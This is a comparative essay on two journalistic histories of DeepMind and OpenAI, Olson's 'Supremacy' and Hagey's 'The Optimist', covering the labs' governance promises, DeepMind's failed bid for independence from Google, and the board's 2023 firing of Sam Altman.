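# Parmy Olson's "Supremacy" and Keach Hagey's "The Optimist": two histories of the AI labs and how they were received beside "Empire of AI"

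## Before the books: two AI labs and their promises of safety, 2010 to 2023

*Supremacy* and *The Optimist* are journalists' histories of DeepMind and OpenAI, two laboratories at the centre of the AI boom of the 2020s. DeepMind is a London company owned by Google, and OpenAI is the San Francisco company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Parmy Olson's *Supremacy*, published in September 2024, tells the story through their leaders, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman, came out in May 2025, on the same day as Karen Hao's more hostile *Empire of AI*. All three books are about people who promised to build a dangerous technology with unusual care.

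### What the labs wanted to build, and what people feared from it

Both laboratories set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter, its statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Olson uses the term more loosely, describing AGI to the podcast Keen On America as AI that "surpasses our brains", and to Justin Hendrix, in *The Race for AI Supremacy* (2024), as AI "as capable as the human brain". She also told Hendrix that some people will probably declare within ten years that AGI has arrived, because the definition is so broad. The vagueness matters because several of the labs' promises take effect only when AGI exists or is close.

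Existential risk is the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Present harms are damage that AI does now, such as bias, exploited labour, copied work and heavy use of energy and water. In *AI's Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, a summary of her book, Olson dwells on present harms from software that makes things up, reinforces prejudice and invades privacy. She recalls a 2021 paper in which researchers at Google and the University of Washington warned that large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT, could amplify racial and gender bias and cause huge environmental harm. She says Google fired two of the researchers.

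Olson told Hendrix that Altman and Hassabis were both concerned early on "not about killer robots, but about this corporate control of AI". That may not be true of some of the people around them, such as Elon Musk, who put money into both labs and has long feared that AI could end civilisation. But it helps explain why far more of the early promises concern who governs the company than how to make a machine safe.

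### DeepMind and its ethics board

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Hassabis was a former chess prodigy and games designer with a doctorate in neuroscience. Legg was a research scientist and an early proponent of AGI. Olson told Keen On America that scientists who talked about AGI at the time were likely to be ridiculed. Legg told her that the three met for lunch at an Italian chain restaurant near University College London because they felt they could not discuss AGI at the university. They formed a company because no university would have paid for the computers they needed.

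British investors showed little interest. Legg knew the American investor Peter Thiel, who put in an initial £1.4 million, according to *The two men who created artificial intelligence*, a review of Olson's book in the New Zealand business publication NBR. "We needed someone crazy enough to fund an AGI" company, Legg told Olson.

Within a few years the large technology companies were offering DeepMind's engineers two or three times their salaries, and Hassabis concluded that he would have to take a big company's money or sell to one. Olson says Facebook offered $800 million. DeepMind's founders wanted an ethics board, with some independent members, that would have legal control of AGI once they had built it. Mark Zuckerberg refused, but Google agreed to the board and offered $650 million. Olson dated the sale to 2015 when she told this story on Keen On America, but Hassabis's official British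 government biography, *Demis Hassabis*, confirms that Google bought the company in January 2014.

If Olson's figures are right, DeepMind's founders accepted $150 million less from Google, which agreed to an ethics board, than they could have had from another buyer. Other terms may have differed too, and Hassabis got on well with Google's co-founder Larry Page, so concern for oversight doesn't account for the whole difference. Still, it is the closest example in this early history of somebody giving up money for a safeguard. The ethics board achieved almost nothing, and a later attempt to win legal independence from Google failed. Olson has said that attempt was part of why she wrote the book.

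### OpenAI, from founding statement to charter

Google's purchase of DeepMind is one of the reasons OpenAI exists. As an early investor in DeepMind, Musk had seen some of its research, and he did not want Google to have sole control of AGI. On 11 December 2015, he and Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, became co-chairs of OpenAI, a new research organisation. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit that would advance AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Its backers committed $1 billion, but OpenAI expected to spend "only a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years.

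The statement contains little about safety. The founders wrote that human-level AI could bring enormous benefits, and that the harm might be just as great if people built it badly or misused it. They also wanted AI to be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". That wording appears in Conn's copy of the announcement, *OpenAI Announced* (2015), and in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published the same week. On OpenAI's website, the sentence now ends "as possible", without "safely".

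OpenAI was saying similar things elsewhere, so it would be wrong to make too much of one adverb. Fortune (2026) reviewed the organisation's filings year by year and found that in 2016 and 2017 it stated a wish to "help the world build safe AI technology". But neither the foundation's nor the company's mission statement now mentions safety explicitly, and one critic whom Fortune cites argues that this will make it hard to hold their boards accountable.

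The 2018 charter is much more specific, and people who accuse OpenAI of breaking its word usually start there. OpenAI wrote that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", borrowing the legal term for a trustee's duty to a beneficiary. It promised to minimise conflicts of interest among staff and stakeholders, and to do the research needed to make AGI safe. It also promised, very oddly for a company, to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first.

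OpenAI gave a typical trigger for stepping aside, a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years, but left the details to "case-by-case agreements". It named nobody outside the company who would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious or how close it was to succeeding. A lab that thought poorly of its rivals could therefore keep the promise without ever acting on it. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles without the commitment to step aside, as index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* pointed out.

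In the charter, OpenAI had already retreated from one of its 2015 positions, saying that it still published most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future. The bigger change came in 2019, when OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and anything beyond it would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said it would need billions of dollars for computing, supercomputers and staff, and knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise the money and still serve its mission. Microsoft became its main financial backer.

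In early 2023, with ChatGPT already a huge success, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* called it important that "efforts like ours submit to independent audits before releasing new systems". It added that at some point independent review might be needed before training began, and that the most advanced developers might have to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. These are mostly opinions about what the industry should do, but a reader could easily take them all as commitments by OpenAI.

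### Why race to build something dangerous?

In its charter, OpenAI warned against "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". A few lines later, it said it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. Olson and Hagey both have to explain how the same people held both views.

The thoughts do fit together if we assume that somebody will build AGI sooner or later, that it matters a great deal who does, and that only the leading developers have much say in how it turns out. A careful person should then try to be among the leaders, even if that means working on the thing they fear. The weak point is that the argument works equally well for everyone who believes it, so each careful newcomer becomes another competitor and gives the others a reason to hurry.

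Musk and Altman started OpenAI partly out of fear of what Google would do with DeepMind. *OpenAI’s Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem*, The Economist's joint review of Hagey and Hao, recounts how a group of OpenAI's safety-minded researchers fell out with Altman in 2021 and left to found Anthropic, which became one of its main rivals. Hao puts most of the blame on OpenAI. She told Hendrix (2025), in *Decolonizing the Future*, that DeepMind talked about AGI as its reason for existing but did not treat the work as a race until OpenAI presented itself as the good alternative and began building ever larger models to stay ahead. The order of events supports her account, though DeepMind might not have stayed patient for long with Google as its owner.

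### Three readings of safety rhetoric

Safety rhetoric here means what the labs and their leaders say in public about the dangers of AI and how carefully they build it, whether or not they mean it. Readers of these books have understood this rhetoric in roughly three ways.

One explanation, which Olson holds, is that the founders were sincere but money and competition overpowered them. She told Keen On America that she does not see Altman or Hassabis "as having malintent", and that the "force of gravity" around big technology companies pulled in what they were building. Andrew Hill of the *Financial Times*, in an interview excerpted on Five Books' *Books by Parmy Olson*, summarizes her view as two visionaries "corralled by corporate interests". DeepMind's insistence on an ethics board supports this, as does the cost of the computers. But an insincere founder would also blame money. OpenAI's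 2019 explanation for its capped-profit company is evidence of the pressure it was under, but not of how hard anyone resisted.

A more suspicious reading is that talk of safety was useful because it won trust, attracted staff and gave the labs influence over regulation. OpenAI came close to admitting that it helped with recruitment. After describing its public-spirited aim and nonprofit structure in its founding statement, it added, "We hope this is what matters most to the best in the field." At DeepMind, former colleagues compared Suleyman to the Pied Piper, and some told Olson that 20 minutes with him had convinced them to join a company that would change the world. On regulation, Olson points to 2023, when Altman toured European capitals and testified before the US Senate. Politicians were delighted to meet a chief executive who seemed to want rules for his own company. One senator asked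 whether he would like to be the regulator himself, and Altman replied that he liked his job. Olson told Hendrix that Altman leans towards authority and controversy so that he can "inoculate himself" against later challenges. Asking for regulation is easy while no rule exists, so a fairer test is what a company does once legislators begin to draft one.

The third reading is that warnings about a distant catastrophe drew attention away from present harms. Critics often switch between a mild and a strong form of this argument. In the mild form, the distraction need not be intentional. A reviewer of *Supremacy* in Diplomatic Courier takes this view, writing that the founders' focus on utopia or extinction "blinds them" to what their products do to people in the near term. This fits one of Olson's anecdotes, in which a former executive remembered DeepMind managers saying, with no hint of sarcasm,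 that they would soon not need to worry about raising money because AGI would abolish the economy. People who believe this will find a biased chatbot a small matter. In the strong form, leaders talk about extinction in order to keep regulators off the subject of bias or labour. That claim needs evidence of intention, which anecdotes like this one do not supply.

These readings can all be true. A founder may honestly fear AGI, notice that saying so helps with hiring, and neglect duller problems as a result. Sincerity often makes people better recruiters. People's private behavior can sometimes help distinguish between the readings. DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google in private for years, which is better evidence of sincerity than a speech, although private efforts can also help to keep idealistic staff.

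### The three authors and their access

Judgements about sincerity depend on who was willing to talk, and here the three writers were in very different positions.

| Author | Employer | Book | Published | Main subject | Interviews | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parmy Olson | Bloomberg Opinion | *Supremacy* | 10 September 2024 | Altman, Hassabis and the power of big technology companies | No figure given | Legg on the record; former staff of both labs |
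| Keach Hagey | *The Wall Street Journal* | *The Optimist* | 20 May 2025 | Altman's life and career | More than 200 | Altman, his family and his circle |
| Karen Hao | Freelance, including for *The Atlantic* | *Empire of AI* | 20 May 2025 | OpenAI and the wider costs of the AI industry | About 300, with some 260 people | About 90 current and former OpenAI people; Altman refused |

Hagey had the most help from her subject, Sam Altman. Her publisher says *The Optimist* (2025) draws on more than two hundred interviews, and The Economist calls it "the authorised version" but "no hagiography". Such access gives a biographer scenes and motives that nobody else can offer, but it also means that many of the motives come from Altman and people who like him. This matters most where she describes how the board fired him in November 2023 and how he returned within days.

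Hao began covering OpenAI in 2019, when, according to her publisher Penguin Random House, she thought they were "the good guys". The company did not take part in her book. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had participated in only two of the forthcoming books about it, Hagey's and one by Ashlee Vance. The Economist thinks this distance gave Hao's account "more bite", and she still had plenty of inside sources. She also interviewed people a company history would normally leave out, including Kenyan workers who sorted violent and sexual text for OpenAI's content filter. She uses this reporting to support her thesis that AI companies behave like colonial empires.

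It is less clear whether Olson interviewed Altman or Hassabis. Kirkus Reviews' *Supremacy* describes a book about the rise of two chief executives and the gradual erosion of their idealism, which might suggest that both talked to her. She quotes Legg directly, and told Hendrix that she had interviewed Altman's former head teacher and people who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. She does not mention interviewing Altman or Hassabis in either of her long conversations about the book, and when she describes their hopes for AGI, she cites what they have told other interviewers. So she seems to have inferred from their public words and their colleagues' memories that neither man had bad intentions. NBR notes that she finished the text in March 2024, only four months after Altman's dismissal and return.

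## September 2024: Parmy Olson's Supremacy

The first half of *Supremacy* is a double biography of Altman and Hassabis that follows their careers and rivalry. The middle has a long section on AI ethics, and Olson told Keen On America that the last quarter is "almost like a polemic by me" about the ethical failings in how companies design these systems. On 9 December 2024, *Supremacy* won the *Financial Times* Business Book of the Year award, worth £30,000.

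In the prologue to *Dominavimas* (2025), the Lithuanian edition of *Supremacy*, Olson compares Altman and Hassabis with Thomas Edison and George Westinghouse, who fought over whose system would supply electricity to millions of customers. Westinghouse's standard was more efficient and became the norm, but Olson thinks the real winner was General Electric. In the same way, she says, Altman and Hassabis amazed the world with ever larger models while the technology giants won the race. The comparison fits well, because General Electric was formed in a merger that took away Edison's control of his own company.

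### How the founders lost control

Olson argues, roughly, that Altman and Hassabis both began by thinking that companies such as Google and Microsoft should not have full control of AGI, because they put profit first. Each man spent years looking for a legal structure that would prevent it. But each also wanted to build AGI first, and that took money and computing power that only the largest technology companies had. A company that pays for a lab expects to sell what the lab makes, and by then the lab can't get the money and computing power it needs elsewhere. So, in her account, the safeguards failed, although neither founder wanted them to.

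The wish to be first matters a great deal because a lab content to come third could have operated on much less money. Olson holds this against the founders, and she writes of their naivety and ego as well as their idealism. She is harsher about the companies, which she accuses of cutting corners and misleading the public about their products. When she says she saw no bad intent, she means the two founders.

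### DeepMind tries to leave Google

DeepMind is Olson's best example, because its founders asked for protection before they sold the company to Google and then spent seven years trying to get it. They demanded an ethics board, for which lawyers in London drafted an agreement, and a commitment that Google would never use their technology for military purposes.

Olson told Keen On America that the board "never actually happened", but reports in the book that it met once, about a year after the sale, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. DeepMind's three founders came, along with Larry Page, Sundar Pichai and the head of Google's legal department. The others were Musk, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and a neuroscientist who had supervised Hassabis's research. Six of the ten worked for DeepMind or Google, so the board was not very independent.

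Google then dropped the board. It told the founders that some members had conflicts of interest, since Musk meant to back other AI projects, and that the board was legally unworkable. The worry about Musk was fair, as he co-founded OpenAI that December, but Google could have replaced him and kept the board. Some of the people chosen for the board suspected that Google simply did not want to give up a profitable technology.

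Google then made DeepMind a series of offers, each of which it later withdrew or let lapse. It was about to reorganise as a group of companies called Alphabet, and suggested that DeepMind could be one of the more independent units. After a year and a half of talks, Google announced Alphabet with no plan to give DeepMind more legal independence. It then proposed making DeepMind a full Alphabet company, but changed its mind because AI had become too important to the main business. Finally, it offered a partial separation. According to a source who had seen the document, Google's leaders signed a term sheet promising DeepMind $15 billion over ten years (a later chapter gives $16 billion). Hassabis liked to tell colleagues that Pichai had signed it himself.

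The founders wanted the new organisation to be a "global interest company", a legal form that did not yet exist. It would give Google an exclusive licence for some of its work and spend most of its effort on medicine, climate and similar problems. A board of nine would run it by majority vote, with three seats for the founders, three for Page, Pichai and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, and three for independent directors. Neither side could win a vote without at least two of the independents. Six wholly independent trustees would sit above the board, and their names and decisions would be public. DeepMind approached a former vice-president, a former head of the CIA and Barack Obama, and according to one of Olson's sources, several candidates agreed.

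In May 2017 Hassabis and Suleyman took more than three hundred staff to Scotland and told them the separation from Google would be complete by September. They asked everyone to keep it secret, sometimes under the code name "watermelon", and some managers advised staff not to discuss it on Gmail. The separation didn't happen by September, and for years afterwards it was always six months away.

The plan had a flaw that more time would not have fixed. Suleyman wanted the new rules to bind Google legally, but nobody at DeepMind could say whether the company could sue if Google used DeepMind's AI for weapons. Staff drew up guidelines against using the technology for bad purposes but could not say what counted as one. A term sheet is only a basis for negotiation, so DeepMind could never demand the $15 billion.

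Meanwhile, DeepMind's successes were giving Alphabet more reason to keep it. Its AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 in front of more than 200 million viewers, and Google then used a second match to court the Chinese government. The founders also lost Page's protection when he stepped down in December 2019. Pichai, who replaced him at Alphabet, wanted the lab to do more for Google's products, and it had lost about $600 million that year.

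In April 2021 Hassabis told the staff by video call that the talks were over and DeepMind would stay with Google. The ethics board would be made up entirely of Google executives, with nobody from DeepMind. A former senior manager told Olson that Google had strung DeepMind along for five years while it grew more dependent on Google. The manager may be right, but most of Olson's sources for this story come from DeepMind's side, and it is just as likely that Google meant what it said at first. Google had little to lose by promising DeepMind independence in 2015, but would have lost a great deal by granting it in 2021. That explanation fits Olson's thesis better than deliberate deception does.

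Money does not explain everything, though. In 2020 DeepMind had nearly a thousand employees. Fewer than a dozen worked on ethics, and only two of those had doctorates and did academic research on it. DeepMind's leaders had told *Wired* that the ethics team would reach 25 within a year, but it got to about 15. Nothing in Olson's account suggests that Google stopped them from hiring more. A former manager blamed the leaders' preoccupation with leaving Google. If so, their campaign for an ethical structure distracted them from work on ethics.

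### Mallaby's account of the same talks

In March 2026 Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and historian of finance, published *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind (Mallaby, 2026). He had access that Olson lacked, including more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong called it "a very good history of DeepMind" in *Book review*.

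Olson's and Mallaby's books agree on the main outline. Mallaby describes a "3-3-3" board, which matches Olson's nine seats. Olson relied heavily on former staff and people who had seen the contracts, while Mallaby had access to Hassabis, who could have corrected her version if it was wrong. This part of the story is therefore probably accurate.

Mallaby and Olson differ on how hard the founders fought. Mallaby reports a plan to walk away from Google. In Olson's telling, Hassabis is a strategist who avoids quarrels with his bosses, and the founders mostly wait for permission. Hoffman warns them that Google's interests are not theirs, and that they should not have spent so much time on a separation Google might never approve. If the founders did have a serious plan to leave, they were less naive than Olson's account makes them look, and staying was more of a choice. Leaving would have meant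 giving up Google's money and computers, which Olson says no ambitious lab will do.

Mallaby also reports that Hassabis lost faith in governance structures of this kind. Olson describes similar doubts, which she traces to a scandal over DeepMind's work with hospitals. She also describes a smaller panel that Suleyman set up to monitor DeepMind's health projects. Its eight members met four times a year, and their decisions were not binding. Suleyman wanted them free to criticise DeepMind in public, so he did not make them sign confidentiality agreements, and as a result DeepMind told them too little. Google closed the panel when it took over the health work.

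Suleyman, who had pushed hardest for the ethics board, came to think that AGI might be safer with Google than with six trustees, because a public company has thousands of shareholders and employees who can object. He had a point about the trustees, though his failure to get the board may have influenced him. Six people chosen by DeepMind's founders would have had enormous power, and Olson asks whether the founders wanted to prevent misuse or just to stay in charge. The LessWrong reviewer noticed that Hassabis identifies with Ender Wiggin, the boy in Orson Scott Card's novel who decides the outcome of a war between species. Someone with that ambition may find it hard to design a board that can overrule him.

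In the end Hassabis gained influence by staying at Google, which merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, in 2023 and put him in charge of both. Shane Legg told Olson that he had once wanted more independence but now thought this outcome might be better. Olson told Keen On America in November 2024 that former DeepMind and Google executives thought Hassabis could be Google's next chief executive. A working board of trustees would have outlasted him, but this kind of influence belongs to whoever has the job, and Hassabis handed over daily operations in August 2026.

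### The case against the industry

Olson says in her prologue that talk of utopia or the end of civilisation distracts people from less dramatic harms, such as racism in AI systems and the possible collapse of creative industries. She makes this argument mainly through Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias. When OpenAI launched in 2015, Gebru drafted an angry open letter. She could not understand why rich white men were worrying about machines taking over the world when Google's software had just labelled Black people as apes. A colleague advised her not to publish it, and she waited several years.

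Olson gives two reasons why the labs' leaders preferred to talk about the distant danger. Hardly any of them had experienced discrimination, and warnings about a product's terrifying power make it sound impressive. She compares the labs to the plastics industry, which promoted recycling from the 1970s although it knew that large-scale recycling was expensive and often inefficient. Less than a tenth of plastic was ever recycled, but politicians talked about recycling bins instead of limits on production.

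The comparison is only partly right, because plastics companies paid for the campaigns that promoted recycling, whereas people with nothing to sell were warning about AI and extinction before OpenAI existed. Olson describes some of them, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and wants the labs to stop. AI companies may well have profited from a fear they did not invent. Olson also points out that investment in generative AI start-ups rose from about $5 billion in 2022 to more than $21 billion in 2023, when warnings of doom were widespread. But 2023 was also ChatGPT's first full year, which seems enough to explain the increase.

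Olson is more convincing about what happened inside Google. Late in 2020, Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who ran its small AI ethics team, heard that forty colleagues had met to discuss the future of large language models without inviting them, and that a product manager had led the part on ethics. They then began a paper with the linguist Emily Bender, published in 2021, over which Gebru and Mitchell both lost their jobs. Bender called the models "stochastic parrots" because in her view they repeat patterns in their training text without understanding it. The paper made the modest recommendation that developers record what text they use, say where it comes from and check it for errors and bias. Olson puts this story straight after Suleyman's remark about employees who can object. It is a good answer to him, because the two specialists could not change Google's course, even though thousands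 of its staff had once forced it to give up a military contract.

Olson's chapter on the "doomers", those who stress catastrophic risks, is mostly about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. She explains why some of its members put AI ahead of poverty. If humans last as long as a typical mammal species, they have about 800,000 years left. With 11 billion people alive at a time, each living 88 years, roughly 100 trillion people are still to come. Even a one in ten million chance of losing them all is as bad, on average, as ten million deaths. Olson goes further and treats the loss as practically infinite, so that any probability of it, however small, outweighs poverty.

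This is a fair account of an argument that some people make, but it doesn't explain well why most of them worry about AI. A few pages later Olson quotes Ajeya Cotra, who helped the foundation Open Philanthropy decide on its grants, as putting the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 to 30 per cent. Someone who believes that has enough reason to worry about the eight billion people alive now, without counting the 100 trillion. The main disagreement is over whether 20 per cent is a sensible estimate, and Olson hardly discusses it.

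Her figures on money are harder to dismiss. Open Philanthropy's spending on long-term AI questions rose from $2 million in 2015 to over $100 million in 2021. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI in health care and criminal justice, had less than $1 million a year. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and the movement's most famous donor, put $500 million into Anthropic.

Olson's argument about monopoly rests partly on size. Google has about 92 per cent of the world's search market, more than Standard Oil's 90 per cent of American oil before regulators broke it up in 1911. More users bring in more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. She also thinks size makes companies timid. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017. One former OpenAI employee told her it felt like "playing with Google's toys". Google soon had its own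 chatbot. By her account, it could have released a decent equivalent of ChatGPT two years before OpenAI, but held back because it feared for its search advertising and reputation.

Olson does not address the awkward possibility that breaking up the giants would spread power more widely but also speed up the race. If Google was holding back a chatbot that might say toxic things, its monopoly kept an unsafe product off the market until OpenAI began to compete.

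### Is AI worth fighting over, and do two companies own it?

Reviews of *Supremacy* were mostly favorable. The main exception was Michael Hiltzik's *Los Angeles Times* review, *A new book chronicles the battle over AI*. He praised Olson as a biographer but thought her "overly captivated by the potential of AI". In his view, she neglects the long history of AI hype and never properly asks whether the technology is worth a battle. He wrote that it might change the world or be "destined to fizzle out", as he thought earlier fashions had.

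When Keen put the criticism to her, Olson said "I completely disagree with that analysis". She pointed to her chapters on ethics and to her argument that academics measure AI by its power and neglect fairness and human well-being because big technology companies fund their field. She had even worried that she was pushing too hard. But Keen had described the complaint as one about ethics, and Olson's reply doesn't answer what Hiltzik wrote, since a writer can harshly criticize an industry's ethics and still believe too much of its advertising.

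Olson was right to take the technology seriously, since AI has not fizzled out. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents working under one researcher wrote it in eleven days. The proof also casts some doubt on Olson's reliance on Bender's view of language models as machines for guessing the next word. That view may be a fair description of how they learn, but it gave readers in 2024 little idea of what the models would soon be able to do.

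Another objection is to her choice of main characters. In the prologue she says that two men have written the script for AI's future. Early in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it had apparently trained quite cheaply, and a South African reviewer concluded that this refuted her thesis.

It does refute the idea that only two groups can compete. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that the best model anyone could download in December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed ones. By then, Anthropic's models were among the strongest in the world, alongside OpenAI's and Google's. A book about the race written now would need to cover at least Anthropic and China as well.

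Her more important claim is that whoever wants to lead will end up depending on a technology giant. The Chinese lab DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, so it is a counterexample, at least to the idea that a lab needs a giant to get near the front. Anthropic's history is close to a repeat of Olson's story. Its founders decided that they would have to build the most powerful systems to make them safe. By the end of 2023, Olson reports, they had taken $2 billion from Google and $1.3 billion from Amazon, and the Google deal included an allowance of free cloud computing.

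## May 2025: Keach Hagey's The Optimist

Olson attributes the labs' lost ideals mainly to money and corporate pressure, whereas Keach Hagey focuses more on Sam Altman's character. *The Optimist* draws on some 250 interviews and follows Altman from his first company, Loopt, through Y Combinator to OpenAI. Her main claim is that he behaved at OpenAI much as he always had.

According to Transformer's *Book review* of Hagey and Hao, Hagey reports complaints about Altman as early as his time at Loopt, where "much of the senior management" told the board that he "sometimes said things that weren't true". Later, a dozen of Loopt's senior leaders wanted a new chief executive. Hagey also writes that Altman narrowly kept his job after allegations that he had helped former colleagues reverse-engineer a competitor's code. Y Combinator co-founder Jessica Livingston was hurt to learn how much of his working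 time was going to OpenAI. A partner there defended him as moral but conflict-avoidant, and added that "sometimes he moves so quickly that he breaks trust".

The Loopt managers are useful witnesses because they had no part in OpenAI's quarrels. They also complained long before Microsoft offered Altman billions, so corporate pressure cannot be the whole explanation. But anyone who talked to a biographer after Altman's firing knew which old stories would interest her. The Y Combinator partner's description suggests a milder reading. Someone who hates conflict may tell two colleagues what each wants to hear, and to them this will look just like calculated lying.

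### Loopt and the uses of fear

Loopt made a phone app that showed people where their friends were. A stalker could misuse it, and Altman raised that risk before critics did. Hagey writes that he "seemed to relish talking about" the privacy fears, and used them to present Loopt as "particularly safety-conscious". He then took the argument to Washington, suggesting that lawmakers could regulate the industry now and that Loopt could help them decide how.

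His approach to AI was similar. In May 2015 he wrote in an email to Elon Musk, later released in their lawsuit, that he thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a project under Y Combinator and said it would "aggressively support" all regulation. Eight years later he offered to help the US Senate regulate AI. He also signed a one-line statement, quoted in The New Atlantis, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

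The parallel shows that Altman learned in his twenties how a founder can gain trust by being the first to name the danger in his own product, but not that he thought the danger was imaginary. People can benefit from warning about dangers that are real. The 2015 email was also a sales pitch, since Altman was writing to a rich man who feared AI and distrusted Google, so it isn't necessarily better evidence of his beliefs than a speech, even though it was private.

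Even Altman's co-founders had trouble telling what he wanted. During the 2017 negotiations over who would run OpenAI, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever emailed him to ask, "Is AGI your primary motivation? How does it connect to your political goals?" Altman explained in court that he had been thinking about running for governor, California Insider reported.

One test of a warning is whether the speaker keeps making it when it stops being useful, and Altman does rather badly on it. In the spring of 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI #12* that Altman's public statements and OpenAI's policy papers no longer mentioned the most important risks of AGI. He accused the company of seeking government money and attempting "regulatory capture", which means shaping regulation to suit itself.

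By September 2026 Altman was again calling for caution. That month he, Hassabis and Musk backed a call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow AI development. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed legislation that would require outside testing of the leading labs' models and let the government block risky training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture". Critics have used that phrase against OpenAI for playing the danger down and against Amodei for playing it up, so it is a poor guide to anyone's motives.

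The 2026 call resembles the Loopt pitch, including the offer to help write the rules. Altman risked little by inviting regulation of a small phone app, but a government that could block training could badly hurt OpenAI or Anthropic. A slowdown might still suit companies that are already ahead, so the suspicion is reasonable even if everyone involved is frightened.

### How the board fired Altman

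Hagey's account of the November 2023 firing first appeared as an article in *The Wall Street Journal* in March 2025. At the time of the firing, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and owed its duty to the mission, not to investors. The board had once had nine members, but three of Altman's allies had left without being replaced. The remaining insiders were Altman, OpenAI's president Brockman and its chief scientist Sutskever. The three outsiders were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

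The outsiders' doubts began in the winter of 2022. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that reviewed new models and features. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary of Hagey's article, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors that this board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, OpenAI's next big model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and he didn't tell them in advance about the launch of ChatGPT.

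In the summer of 2023, a director heard by chance that something was odd about the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other companies. Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* recounts that the board took months to find out that Altman personally owned the fund, which was worth $175 million. Altman said he had made the arrangement for tax reasons, that it was temporary and that he did not benefit from it.

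Sutskever then phoned Toner, which he rarely did, and suggested that she talk to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Murati told her that Altman would say whatever got people to do what he wanted and, if that failed, would undermine them. After Murati criticised his management, Altman brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she agreed not to share her feedback with the board. He had also told Murati that OpenAI's legal department saw no need for the safety board to review GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4. When she checked, the company's top lawyer said he had never told Altman that.

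Sutskever had his own grievances. Altman had promised both him and another scientist, Jakub Pachocki, control over the direction of research. In October 2023, Toner published an article criticising OpenAI, and Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board because of it. McCauley had not said this, and Hagey considers it the most egregious of the lies.

Sutskever and Murati sent the outside directors long files of evidence by self-deleting email. By then the directors were so wary that they wondered whether Sutskever was a spy sent by Altman to test their loyalty. On 16 November the three outside directors and Sutskever voted on a video call to fire Altman and remove Brockman from the board. In public they said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid".

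The board made Murati interim chief executive and counted on her support. But the directors wanted to protect her as a source, so they explained little to the staff, and they did not tell even Murati why they had acted. She and other executives soon gave them thirty minutes to explain the decision or resign, and said the whole executive team would otherwise quit. Nearly every employee, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman was back within days, and staff came to call the episode "the Blip".

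### What the witnesses said under oath

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying its nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) explained that the jurors did not rule on the merits and that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The verdict therefore does not settle whether Altman misled his board. The testimony is more useful because much of it covers the same events as Hagey's account.

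In a deposition on 1 October 2025, lawyers read Sutskever two sentences from Hagey's article. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records that he confirmed the first, that he had been waiting for a board that might replace Altman. He had wanted a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and had been considering the idea for at least a year. He denied the second, that he had expected employees to cheer, and said he had not expected them to feel strongly either way. Sutskever had not spoken to Hagey for the article, so she must have learned about his hopes from other people or from documents. She got the important point right, but readers should be more careful with her claims about people's feelings than with her claims about their actions.

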